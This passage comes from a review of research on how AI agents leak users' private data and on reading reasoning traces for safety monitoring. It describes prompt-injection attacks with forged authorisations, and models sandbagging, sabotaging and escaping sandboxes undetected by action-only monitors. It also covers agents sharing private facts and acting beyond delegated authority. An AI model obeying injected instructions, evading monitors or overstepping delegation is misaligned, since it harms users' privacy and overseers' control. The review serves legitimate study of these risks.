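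Otroshi Shahreza also asked about things unrelated to anyone's data, such as the office's opening hours or the deadline for a form. The smaller Olmo model still repeated other people's records in 32% of its replies about the deadline. No other model exceeded 7% on either question, and the larger Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models stayed at or below 1%.

Most models ignore data that the question does not touch on, but they recall data that it mentions, even when they should refuse and could do so without knowing the value. The test was easy, though, because it used only three short records. An inbox with thousands of messages contains far more that might seem relevant to a request.

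### Tool results

When an agent calls a tool, the tool's design determines how much data comes back, and the user never sees what the tool returns. For example, a calendar tool may return every entry for the week when the agent needs only the free afternoons.

Green and colleagues' second test came closer to this kind of work. Agents had up to ten actions to carry out tasks on simulated shopping, Reddit and GitLab sites, and they read the text of each page along with background material such as a chat. The reasoning models kept private data out of their actions in 84% to 95% of tasks. Seven of the eight did better than the ordinary model from the same family, so the decline in privacy protection seen in some models in the profile test did not recur in web tasks.

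As before, reasoning models wrote up to six times as much as ordinary models told to reason step by step, and their traces contained more private data. Because web tasks were slow and expensive to run, Green and colleagues based most of their analysis on the single questions.

### Stored memory

Memory moves facts from one context to another. If a user discusses a diagnosis while drafting a letter to a doctor, the diagnosis may appear in the model's input months later, when the task is to negotiate with a landlord.

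In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) built a test around such cases. Their ten synthetic users had an average of 147 stored facts each, on topics such as health, money, housing and relationships. For each of 49 tasks, GPT-5 labelled which facts the agent could appropriately share. The agent then pursued the task in conversation with another agent, and each had its own user's stored facts.

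With reasoning, agents running Qwen3 4B shared 4.0% of the inappropriate facts in their messages, compared with 3.6% without it. For Qwen3 8B, the rates were 2.2% and 1.8%. These rates are low, but the list of facts is long. At a rate of 4%, an agent shares four of every 100 facts that are unsuitable for the task.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning giving private data more chances to surface. This is a conjecture, because they measured the agents' messages and not their reasoning traces. Agents with reasoning may instead share more of everything, since they also passed on more of the facts that the task required. All the models were open-weight, with at most 70 billion parameters. Even with a large memory to draw on, the most thorough model supplied less than half of the information its tasks needed.

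### Conclusions the model infers

The model can also infer personal data that none of these sources contains on its own. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, and the calendar shows a lunch at the same time. The contacts list identifies the guest as a recruiter at a competitor, and the search history includes a query about whether non-compete clauses are valid. The assistant concludes that the employee may be looking for another job and includes this in the report to the employee's manager.

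They define the risk as a sensitive conclusion that no single tool result is enough to support, but some combination of two or more results is. They built 1,000 tasks that meet this definition. In each, the model chose from six tools and received prepared results from the ones it chose. It could complete the task without stating the sensitive conclusion, and nobody told it which conclusion that was.

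With reasoning turned off, six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and leaked the conclusion in 88.6% of their final answers. GPT-5.4 leaked least, at 86.4%. Leaks became more common as tasks required more tools, rising from 78.7% with two to 93.4% with five.

Qiao and colleagues then turned reasoning on for four of the models, leaving out GPT-5.4 because they had no reasoning trace from it. Three of the four, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were 2026 models. Leaks in final answers fell from 89.4% to 81.4%, but the conclusion also appeared in 82.4% of the traces. The two sets of leaks overlapped but were not identical, as the counts for all 4,000 runs show.

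| | Conclusion in the final answer | Conclusion absent from the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion in the trace | 2,855 | 440 |
| Conclusion absent from the trace | 402 | 303 |

In 11% of runs, the model worked out the sensitive fact and kept it from the user, but anyone with access to the trace could read it. In another 10%, the conclusion appeared only in the final answer, so checking the trace would not have caught the leak. Qiao and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes models better at both combining fragments of information and withholding the result.

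Every task was designed to contain the pieces of a secret, so these percentages do not estimate how often assistants expose their users in ordinary work. Some of the secrets are also odd. In one worked example, one tool result supplies a legend for decoding the protected conclusion that a person "has packet addressing signals in a network communication trace", which few people would recognise as a fact about their private life. The recruiter's lunch illustrates the danger better, but it was not a measured case.

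Otroshi Shahreza tested inference more directly by asking for facts that the model had to derive from a record, such as whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis. Each question had a second version in which one changed field reversed the answer, so a model that gave the same answer to both would get one wrong. With reasoning on, the model Apertus 8B answered both versions correctly in 91% of pairs, up from 26% with reasoning off. The final answer was only "yes", "no" or a number, which a filter looking for names and identifiers would let through.

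Refusals could also disclose the answer. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B refused the mental-health question for 75% of people who had a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of those who did not. It had checked the diagnosis in its trace before refusing, so a refusal suggested that the person had one.

*Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling and LLM Routing* (2026) argues that removing names from the input does not prevent a model from inferring personal attributes, citing earlier experiments in which models deduced them from apparently harmless text.

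### Filtering data before it enters

Since instructions have so little effect on recall, a developer might prefer to keep unneeded data out of the model's input. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes an early design for this that uses two models. The first reads the user's task and full profile, and selects the fields the task requires. The second receives only those fields and talks to the outside party. Nothing the outside party writes reaches the first model, so a deceptive message cannot make it release more. Green and colleagues later rebuilt the paper's test questions for their own study.

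An ordinary agent built on Gemini Ultra protected 94% of private fields when the other party asked plainly, but only 45% when the other party invented a special circumstance, such as an alien invasion that made it necessary to reveal the user's age. With the filter, the agent protected 97% in both cases, but it supplied only 89% of the information it should have shared in response to plain questions, down from 99%. If the second model lacks something it needs, it can ask the user.

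The filter works less well when the task is described vaguely. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave it only a broad area, such as "recommendation", instead of the specific scenario, average protection fell from 97% to 69%. For film recommendations it fell from 96% to 50%. People often give agents requests like "sort out my week", which give a filter little information about the task. The tests also used 2024 models and single questions. The profiles were already divided into labelled fields, whereas an email can mix several people's affairs in one paragraph.

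Filtering also requires the first model to read the whole profile, so a provider that hosts both models receives as much personal data as it would without filtering. Filtering protects the user more if the first model runs on their own device, because the provider then receives only the selected data.

Even after filtering, an agent may infer personal information from the data that remains. In the expense-report example, a good filter would remove the search history, which has nothing to do with expenses. It would probably keep the restaurant charge, the lunch and the guest's name and employer, because an expense report may need all of them, but those details are enough to raise a suspicion.

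Even so, filtering private data out of the input can prevent leaks that controls on the trace or the final answer cannot. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested eight proprietary models and found that private data in the input can affect the wording of outputs that never mention it. An adversary can train a decoder on a model's public interface and use it to recover digits or yes-or-no facts about that model's users. Privacy instructions and output filters did not prevent this. The tests covered only those two kinds of fact, but they suggest that private data can leak even if the model never writes it down.

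For the employee with the chemotherapy appointment, the safest input would be a calendar that marks Tuesday as busy and gives no reason. The assistant could still rebook the trip, though it might have to ask whether the employee could move the appointment.

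## From reasoning to answers, tools and memory

Most calendars include the reason for an appointment, so the word "chemotherapy" will often reach the model's input and its reasoning trace. From there, it can reach outsiders by several routes besides the assistant's reply. To check how soon the employee can fly, the assistant might search the web for advice on flying after chemotherapy, and the search company then holds a health query from the employee's account. The assistant might mention the treatment in the "special assistance" field of an airline's booking form. It might block out Tuesday in a calendar that colleagues can open, with the reason in the title. If the airline has its own agent, the assistant might tell that agent why the date changed. It might also save a note about the treatment for the next time it books a trip.

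All of these are final answers, but the employee may never see them.

An agent can leak a fact without stating it. *PrivacyFlow* describes a pilot in which an agent sent a manager an agenda that left out a confidential audit of that manager but mentioned "remediation actions" and deviations from a procedure, from which the manager could infer the audit. Agents in the pilot also put otherwise acceptable facts where too many people could see them, such as a group thread. Across 240 steps, the researchers counted 87 privacy failures, and in 67 of them the agent had completed the user's task.

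### Agents that work across several applications

*Capable but Careless* (June 2026) introduced AgentCIBench, a test that measures how often agents share inappropriate information when nobody is trying to trick them. Its 117 scenarios take place in a simulated workspace with six applications, including a messenger, a calendar and a to-do list. In 75 scenarios, the request is vague, such as "summarise my list". In 24, the material would be appropriate for a different recipient, and in 18, the inappropriate items appear next to the ones the task needs.

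On average, fifteen agents included everything they should have in 68.8% of scenarios and leaked something in 67.9%. Twelve of them leaked in more than half. How well an agent completed the tasks poorly predicted whether it would leak. Among agents that did well on the tasks, the share of attempted scenarios with a leak ranged from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of all scenarios, but it declined 41.9% of them and leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted.

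In these runs the agents read the applications' contents as structured text. In a 50-scenario test, two Claude agents had to click through the live applications instead. Among runs that produced a message or other output, Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of 14 and Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. The other runs produced no output, many because the agent ran out of steps, so these rates are rough.

In one live run, a user who was going out asked Opus 4.7 to check the to-do list and send a colleague, Nora, a quick status update with what remained. The agent sent her all 12 items, including the plumber, the vet and the dry-cleaner. In the reasoning quoted from its first step, the agent considered only which items were unfinished, not who Nora was: "All todos are unchecked, so all are remaining." Most people would see that a status update for a colleague does not need to include the vet, although a literal reading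 of the request supports sending the whole list.

The scenarios are harder than ordinary work. An automated search generated them and favoured those in which other agents completed the task and leaked information, so the results are better for ranking agents than for estimating how often they leak in daily use. Newer models have replaced several of those tested.

PrivacyBench, the test that accompanies *PrivacyFlow*, evaluates agents over a longer period. Each of its 986 sequences has four to eight tasks, with new emails and calendar entries arriving between them. Every sensitive fact has a hidden list of the people who may know it. Six models avoided leaks in 68.1% to 89.5% of individual tasks, but in only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences. Between 86% and 92% of the leaks occurred in tasks where the agent had done what the user wanted, so a user who checks only whether the work got done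 would miss most of them.

*CI-Work* (2026), a test of agents in simulated offices, found that more useful agents often committed more violations. This link was weak in AgentCIBench, where Opus 4.7 combined high usefulness with few leaks, so the trade-off does not look inevitable.

### Whether reasoning about norms helps

Models can usually identify private information when asked. *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 cases in which an agent has already read a user's messages and files and must take the final action. When asked directly, the model classed the private information as sensitive 98.0% of the time. When it had to act, it leaked private information in 33.1% of cases, despite instructions to be discreet. Wang and colleagues found that the model rarely considered privacy in the reasoning traces behind these leaks. Typically,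 it judged all the information relevant and moved on to drafting the email.

More reasoning of this kind does not reduce leaks much. In the same tests, Qwen3 8B leaked in 39.8% of cases with reasoning off and 43.2% with it on, and the rates for Qwen3 14B were 37.5% and 36.1%. However, *CIMemories*, a test of stored memory described below, found fewer violations when a larger Qwen3 model used reasoning.

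Leaks fall much further when the model has to reason about the flows themselves. PrivacyChecker, Wang and colleagues' method, is a prompt with two main steps. The model first lists every flow the task might involve and specifies all five of its parameters. It then decides whether each flow is appropriate, gives a short reason, and writes its message accordingly. Leaks fell from 33.1% to 8.3% of cases for GPT-4o and from 36.1% to 7.3% for DeepSeek-R1. The messages became slightly less helpful, with GPT-4o's score falling from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3.

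DeepSeek-R1 still leaked information in 36 cases. In 18 of them, it listed the flow but wrongly judged it acceptable. In another 11, it correctly judged the flow unacceptable but sent the information anyway, so an agent's stated judgment doesn't guarantee what it will send.

PrivacyChecker still reduced leaks when the agents used working email and document tools. According to Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, OpenAI's o3 with ordinary privacy instructions leaked in 17.4% of two-tool cases on the written test and 24.3% with live tools. With PrivacyChecker, the rates were 7.3% and 6.7%. It helped less in tasks with three tools, where the leak rate with live tools fell from 28.6% to 16.7%.

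### Training a model to reason about norms

In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) first prompted models to go through every personal detail they had been given and explain whether sharing it was necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate. They then tried to build this habit into models by training them on about 700 synthetic examples, each with a task, some details the task requires and some the model should withhold.

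Lan's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), gives the scoring rule:

Score = (required keywords present ÷ all required keywords) − (restricted keywords present ÷ all restricted keywords)

Suppose a message to the travel desk must contain "Tuesday" and "unavailable", and must leave out "chemotherapy" and "oncologist". A message that includes both required words and neither forbidden word scores 1. Adding "chemotherapy" lowers the score to ½. An empty message scores 0, so the model gains nothing by refusing. A response without separate reasoning and answer sections scores −1. For each task, the training software samples several responses and makes the model more likely to produce those that score above the group's average.

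On held-out synthetic examples, the share of answers with no restricted keywords rose for all six models in the main experiment. For Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 46.9% to 75.0%, and the model also included all the required details slightly more often. PrivacyLens was a harder test of whether the improvement would carry over, because its contexts are longer and the agent uses tools. Microsoft's figures are as follows.

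| Model | Leaks, original model | Leaks, prompt only | Leaks, after training | Helpfulness out of 3 (original, prompt, training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78, 1.17, 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99, 2.13, 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05, 1.29, 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37, 2.27, 2.30 |

Training reduced leaks by about a third for three of the four models. Two of those three became slightly more helpful, and Qwen2.5 14B became slightly less helpful. For Mistral, the prompt alone prevented slightly more leaks than training did, but mostly by making the model less useful. Llama started with few leaks partly because it did little of what users asked. Among its helpful responses, leaks fell from 38.9% to 29.4%.

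These are small models from 2024, and even after training, three of them leaked in almost a third of cases. The keyword score is also crude, as the dissertation acknowledges. A model could get a perfect score by writing "cancer clinic" in place of "oncologist".

The prompt also helped larger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's leak rate fell from 30.4% to 23.1% with the prompt. With extended reasoning but no prompt, the rate was 32.0%, and with both it was 20.1%. As with PrivacyChecker, the content of the reasoning mattered more than having the model reason at all.

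### Planning the flows before acting

PrivacyFlow, published in October 2026, puts this reasoning in a separate planning stage. Before the agent acts, a planner lists the data the task might use and records whom each item concerns, who created it and why, and what each recipient already knows. A second step, meant to catch cases like the manager's agenda, simulates what the recipients could infer from the planned messages. Further steps compare each flow with the norms of its original context, then approve the plan, revise it, block it or consult the user. A separate executor carries out the approved plan.

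PrivacyFlow cut the number of tasks with a leak by 53% to 80%, depending on the model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of whole sequences without a leak rose from 37.8% to 68.8%. A plain instruction to preserve privacy, tested on three models, changed the share of leak-free tasks by at most 3.2 points and made one model worse.

The drawbacks varied by model. The average usefulness score fell from 0.96 to 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but from 0.90 to 0.72 for DeepSeek V3.2. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, each sequence took 3.9 times as long. GPT-5.4 asked for the user's approval in 89% of tasks, which returns most of the privacy decisions to the person who had delegated the work. The "user" in these tests was another model that accepted most plans, so the results are weak evidence of how people would respond to so many questions.

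Most of the remaining failures came from the early stages. The researchers classified 200 of these failures, and in half of them the planner had chosen more revealing content than the task needed, such as a street address when the recipient only had to confirm a postcode. The software also doesn't force the executor to use only the approved data.

### Writing the fact down in order to withhold it

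All three methods have the model write about the information it is supposed to protect. In the chemotherapy example, PrivacyChecker would have the assistant record a flow with the employee as data subject, cancer treatment as information type and the travel desk as recipient, and then mark it as inappropriate. The message to the travel desk would not mention the illness, but the trace would reveal it by naming the information type, even if the assistant never copied out the calendar entry.

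Lan and colleagues' prompt goes further, because it requires the model to judge every personal detail, including those unrelated to the task. Their training does not discourage this. The score depends only on the answer, so a trace that repeats every restricted keyword gets the same score as one that repeats none. PrivacyFlow's planner produces the fullest record, with the sensitivity and origin of each item. When it finds that a recipient could infer something sensitive, it adds the inference as a new item.

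None of these evaluations measured what the methods added to the traces. Wang and colleagues counted leaks only in the agent's final action, and PrivacyFlow deliberately does not score reasoning that never reaches a recipient. Green and colleagues found that models readily copy personal data into their traces without being asked, so these methods probably increase the amount of private data in the traces.

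Much of the benefit also seems to come from writing the judgment out. When Wang and colleagues had the models judge the flows without writing the judgments out, leaks rose from 8.3% to 11.4% for GPT-4o and from 15.9% to 30.6% for Qwen3 14B without reasoning. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi et al., 2025) also used models' written explanations of their decisions to find what was unclear about a situation. Clarifying those points improved precision by up to 13.3% and recall by up to 22.3%.

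But a model may not need to list the secrets. One defence in *Capable but Careless* has the agent write down who the recipient is and what norms apply to that person before it writes the message. Across three models, leaks in attempted scenarios fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of messages that included everything they needed rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. The assistant could write that the travel desk needs dates and destinations but not reasons, which reveals nothing about the employee.

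That result may overstate the defence's benefit, because the search that produced the scenarios favoured ones where undefended agents failed, which left plenty of room for improvement. Nobody measured these traces either, so an agent might still list the secrets while working out what the recipient should receive. The approach did, however, do better than a separate model that removed unsuitable items from finished messages. That filter cut leaks across all scenarios from 37.7% to 10.2%, but it had no information about the task and deleted so much that the share of complete messages fell from 63.3% to 22.5%.

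The value of a method that reveals less private information in the answer but more in the reasoning trace depends on who can read the trace. It is a good tradeoff if the employee runs the assistant on a personal laptop. If the employer runs it and keeps the traces, the method hides the diagnosis from the travel desk but makes it easier to find in the employer's records.

### Hostile text that redirects a flow

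The leaks described so far were accidental, but an outsider can also cause one deliberately by planting text in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. This attack is known as prompt injection. It works because the user's request, a colleague's email and a stranger's web page all reach the model as text in one input, and the model has to infer whose wishes each passage expresses and what authority that person has. If it gets this wrong, it may send data from the inbox or calendar to someone the user never meant to share it with. Anything already in the reasoning trace is also in the input, so it may be sent too.

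Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argued in May 2026 that agents often have to act on what they read, so the usual defence is misdirected. That defence treats the problem as instructions hidden in data, and tries to stop the agent from obeying anything it reads while working. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The agent needs to establish whether the approval is real, because if it ignores all such statements, it will also ignore genuine approvals.

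They therefore describe prompt injection as a violation of contextual integrity. The attacker supplies a false value for one of the five parameters, such as the sender or the transmission principle, that would make the action appropriate if it were true. An attacker can also argue, without falsifying any parameter, that the action serves everyone's interests. This targets the evaluation that comes next in Nissenbaum's theory.

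This fits personal data well. If the assistant sends the employee's calendar to whoever wrote a hotel's web page, the recipient is wrong and the employee's consent does not cover the flow, regardless of how the writer caused it. The fit is looser for other actions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian model any action as a flow from whoever requested it to whatever it affects. But an agent tricked into deleting a file has not necessarily moved information about anyone, so calling the deletion a privacy violation stretches a theory about personal information.

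Their experiments support the practical part of the argument. Two detectors trained to spot injected instructions did at best slightly better than guessing on 8,400 emails, half of which falsely claimed that someone had authorised the agent to reply. In another test, a model repeatedly revised deceptive emails sent to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had not authorised the assistant to send anything, but it replied to the revised emails in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised emails. In the published example, the assistant recognised in its reasoning that the authorisation in the first email was an outsider's claim. After the revisions, it treated the same claim as the user's own instruction.

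They also argue that no fixed policy can solve the problem completely. Two situations can look identical to the agent even though the approval is genuine in one and invented by an attacker in the other. The agent must therefore act with the same probability, *p*, in both. It wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p* and carries out the attack with probability *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other.

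The proof does not show that such pairs of situations must exist. If the agent can verify the sender cryptographically or ask the user, the two situations no longer look the same. The argument is best read as a reason to give agents ways to check claims, because better judgment alone can't tell apart cases that look identical.

Leaks of this kind can happen without a forged approval. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, had language models play two people in conversation, one of whom wanted private information from the other. In one scenario, a billing office needed a student's bank details to pay a refund, but a fellow student asked for them, and the model playing the first student handed them over. All four models tested made this kind of mistake, although they handled legitimate requests correctly. The models were playing characters, so they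 may behave differently as assistants guarding a user's data.

Agents can also mix up flows without any deception. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents emails that combined a task the user had authorised with an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. An explicit rule that outside messages needed approval stopped this in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and reduced it to 12% in GPT-5.2.

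A record of earlier exchanges helped agents recognise what they were allowed to do. Without one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of requests that went beyond what the user had delegated. The rate fell to 7.0% after the model had handled some legitimate requests from the same person. The improvement was smaller for two other models. But an attacker who can influence the early exchanges can use that record to make later requests look normal.

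### Memory that crosses contexts

Saved memory lets an agent use facts from earlier sessions, but it also brings those facts into sessions where different norms apply. A note that the employee is having chemotherapy would help the assistant avoid treatment days when booking the next trip, but it would also be in the assistant's input when the employee asks for help writing to a landlord.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models misuse such notes. As in Sharma and colleagues' test, there were ten synthetic users with about 147 stored facts each, and GPT-5 labelled which facts suited each task. GPT-5 played people with strong, moderate and weak privacy concerns, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each task, such as applying for a loan, the tested model received all the user's memories and wrote one message.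 The message typically needed about 7 of the facts and should have left out 84.

The main measure counts a fact as violated if it appears in any message where it doesn't belong. For GPT-5, the share of violated facts rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran each prompt five times, the share reached 25.1%. The model revealed different facts each time, so small risks added up. A fact with a 5% chance of appearing in any one message has a 23% chance of appearing at least once in five.

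This explains why the rates look much higher than those from Sharma and colleagues, who found that agents shared 2% to 4% of unsuitable facts. Their figure is an average over conversations, while Mireshghallah and colleagues' is a running total. The running total is closer to what a user will have disclosed after months with an assistant, since the user cannot take back what a landlord has read. But few people would send five versions of every message, so for GPT-5 the 9.6% is more realistic than the 25.1%.

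Over five runs, the other models ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen3 32B. GPT-4o also included only 44% of the facts its messages needed, the lowest share of any model. GPT-5's score may look better than it should because GPT-5 wrote the labels.

Models often chose the right topic but shared too much about it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office most of the financial details the office needed, but also some it didn't need. Other errors were harder to explain. One message told a landlord that the user's nursing licence had been suspended, and another gave a benefits coordinator the case number of the user's divorce. Stricter prompts made GPT-5 share less overall, including less of what the task required. Violations rose steadily as the researchers added unsuitable facts to the memory stored about a user and kept the useful ones the same.

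The test does not include tools or longer conversations. It also puts every memory into the input, whereas some products retrieve only the memories that seem relevant. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that the results are hard to reproduce because much of the released data lacks labels, and that many of the memories make sense only alongside others.

Training can help with memory, but how much depends on the method. *It Takes Two* (2026) tested a small Qwen3 model on 48 tasks from *CIMemories*. The untrained model committed violations on about 26% of facts. Lan and colleagues' training lowered that rate only to about 21%, while the paper's own method, in which a model learns from its own outputs, lowered it to below 5%. Training for other goals can make matters worse. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained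 to be more helpful may start volunteering sensitive memories where they do not belong, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

*CIMemories* counts a fact as revealed only if the message states it in full, so it misses facts that are only hinted at. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical cancer survivor who has a legal right not to tell insurers about the illness. This person discusses fears of a relapse with a chatbot that has memory turned on, and later asks it for help with an insurance form. The chatbot never mentions cancer, but it uses what it remembers to refer to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software then rates the applicant as a higher risk. KC and colleagues argue that each step could be lawful on its own, and that the harm becomes visible only when someone follows the information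 from the first conversation to the last.

Memory can also pass between agents. KC and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left notes in shared file storage during an internal security test. Agents working on other tasks found the notes, and exposed login details spread among the agents, although nobody had designed or authorised that flow.

KC and colleagues propose that memory systems keep each fact's original context and enforce the limits that come with it, instead of retrieving whatever seems relevant to the current task. A chatbot built this way would leave what the user had said about a relapse out of the insurance form. The employee's case is harder because the treatment dates came from health care and the assistant needs them for work travel. The assistant could save a less revealing note, such as "unavailable on alternate Tuesdays until June", which is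 enough to book trips and would do little harm if it appeared in a message to a landlord.

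## What safety monitors gain from reading the reasoning

A vague note about alternate Tuesdays keeps the employee's illness out of later messages, but the illness is still in the trace where the assistant first inferred it. If the provider checks its agents for harmful behaviour, a monitor may read that trace. Whether it should depends partly on the benefit, some of which can be measured as the harmful behaviour the monitor catches with the trace and would miss without it.

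### Why a trace can reveal an intention

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) presents the safety argument for reading reasoning traces. The 41 researchers who wrote this position paper include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

One argument for monitoring reasoning is that developers mostly reward reasoning models for good final answers and ignore how the models reached them. A model that has learned to look harmless in its answers can therefore still write "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in its reasoning, and some models have. A monitor that finds such a line before the agent acts can block the action, replace it with a safer one or send the case for closer review.

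On hard tasks, a model may have to write its reasoning down. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which can perform only a limited number of computing steps in a row before producing the next piece of text. A longer chain of steps has to pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. Planning sabotage while avoiding detection probably takes such a chain. Models often think out loud on easier tasks too, which also helps monitors, but they don't need to, and later models may stop.

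Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning a model writes down may look innocent while the incriminating part stays unwritten. They also acknowledge that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, so unsuspicious reasoning on an easy task is weak evidence that a model is safe.

Reasoning traces should help most when the action itself looks innocent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gives the example of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model did not know the right one or pretended not to. Traces are less necessary for catching an agent that wipes a database, because a monitor can see the harm from the action alone.

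Traces can also expose prompt injection. Korbak and colleagues quote a trace in which an agent explains that it is transferring money because of instructions on a website. A monitor that found a similar line in the travel assistant's trace could stop the assistant from sending the employee's calendar to a stranger.

### Uplift

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue that efforts to keep traces readable are justified only if monitors perform better with them than with the agent's actions alone. The improvement is called uplift:

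Uplift = detection rate with the trace − detection rate without it

Suppose agents misbehave in 100 runs. A monitor that sees only their actions catches 70, and one that also reads their traces catches 85, an uplift of 15 percentage points. A provider that cited all 85 to justify its access to traces would overstate their benefit, because it could have caught 70 of those runs from actions alone.

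A monitor can also raise its detection rate by flagging everything, so the comparison has to account for false alarms. OpenAI does this by multiplying the share of bad runs a monitor catches by the share of good runs it doesn't flag.

The privacy loss from reading the trace should likewise include only what the trace adds, such as an inferred diagnosis. OpenAI's "action-only" monitor receives the agent's inputs, tool calls, tool results and outputs, so withholding the trace alone would not keep the chemotherapy appointment from it. Weighing uplift against only the additional privacy loss makes reading the trace easier to defend.

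Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, give uplift a formal definition. They call the prompt *X*, the trace *Z* and the property that the monitor is looking for *Y*, for example whether a piece of code cheats its tests. Uplift, written δ, is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees the prompt and trace, minus the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees only the prompt. They prove that

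0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(*Y*; *Z* | *X*))

The term I(*Y*; *Z* | *X*), the conditional mutual information, measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the property for someone who already knows the prompt. If the trace reveals nothing about cheating beyond what the prompt reveals, the term is zero and so is the uplift. If the term is 0.02 nats (natural units of information), the uplift can be at most 20 percentage points.

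This is an upper limit, and real monitors fall short of it. They may misread the trace, or understand it and still misjudge the behaviour. Anwar and colleagues expect the second error to be more common with current models, because a plausible excuse in the trace can mislead a monitor.

They also prove that a trace can help predict what a model will output without helping to predict the property at all. This may often be true of private facts. The word "chemotherapy" in the trace helps predict that the assistant will tell the travel desk about Tuesday, but not whether the assistant will misbehave. A monitor that looks for leaks of health data is an exception, because it has to recognise a diagnosis to detect a leak.

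The measured benefit of reading the trace depends on the baseline. Anwar and colleagues compare the trace with the prompt alone, while Davies and Bearman compare it with the agent's actions. In the formal model, the property being monitored depends only on the prompt and the output, so a perfect monitor that could already see the output would gain nothing from the trace. The trace would then be useful only because it comes before the output or because real monitors are imperfect. The model doesn't cover sandbagging, because nobody can tell from a wrong answer alone whether it was deliberate.

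### How much monitors gain in tests

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) introduced the tests that OpenAI uses to measure monitors. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first did, such as whether a hint changed its answer or whether it cheated on a coding task. The monitor sees the first model's reasoning trace, its actions or both. For GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors that saw the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, and they generally improved as traces grew longer.

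The results behind this average vary widely between behaviours. In one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted server. A monitor that saw both the trace and the actions caught every successful attack, which OpenAI attributes to how incriminating the actions were. In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage a reconstruction of OpenAI's own systems while doing ordinary coding work. Monitors that saw its actions detected far more sabotage than those that read only its trace. OpenAI concludes that for many severe kinds of misbehaviour, the actions alone would be incriminating enough. A provider that monitors only for such actions therefore has a weak reason to read the trace.

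But monitors that watch only actions also miss a lot. AISI had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives figures for the weakest sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it made an attempt, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. At best, reading the trace as well would have caught that 45%. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

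Other developers publish similar tests. Davies and Bearman found that Google DeepMind reports results for monitors that see only actions, only reasoning traces, or both, and that Anthropic compares monitors with and without the reasoning on a sabotage test. The tasks, conditions and metrics differ, so the results do not show whether reading Claude's traces helps more than reading GPT's. Most of the tests also concern sabotage, cheating or hidden influences on an answer, and the benefit of reading the reasoning could be quite different for an assistant that manages a calendar.

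A business that deploys a hosted model probably gains less from monitoring its reasoning than the provider does, because the business usually receives only a summary of that reasoning. When AISI tested Astra on long simulated cyber tasks through the service that customers use, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

### The Hugging Face incident

The notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another in July 2026 were part of a larger incident. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access and had to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. Some of the tasks were impossible.

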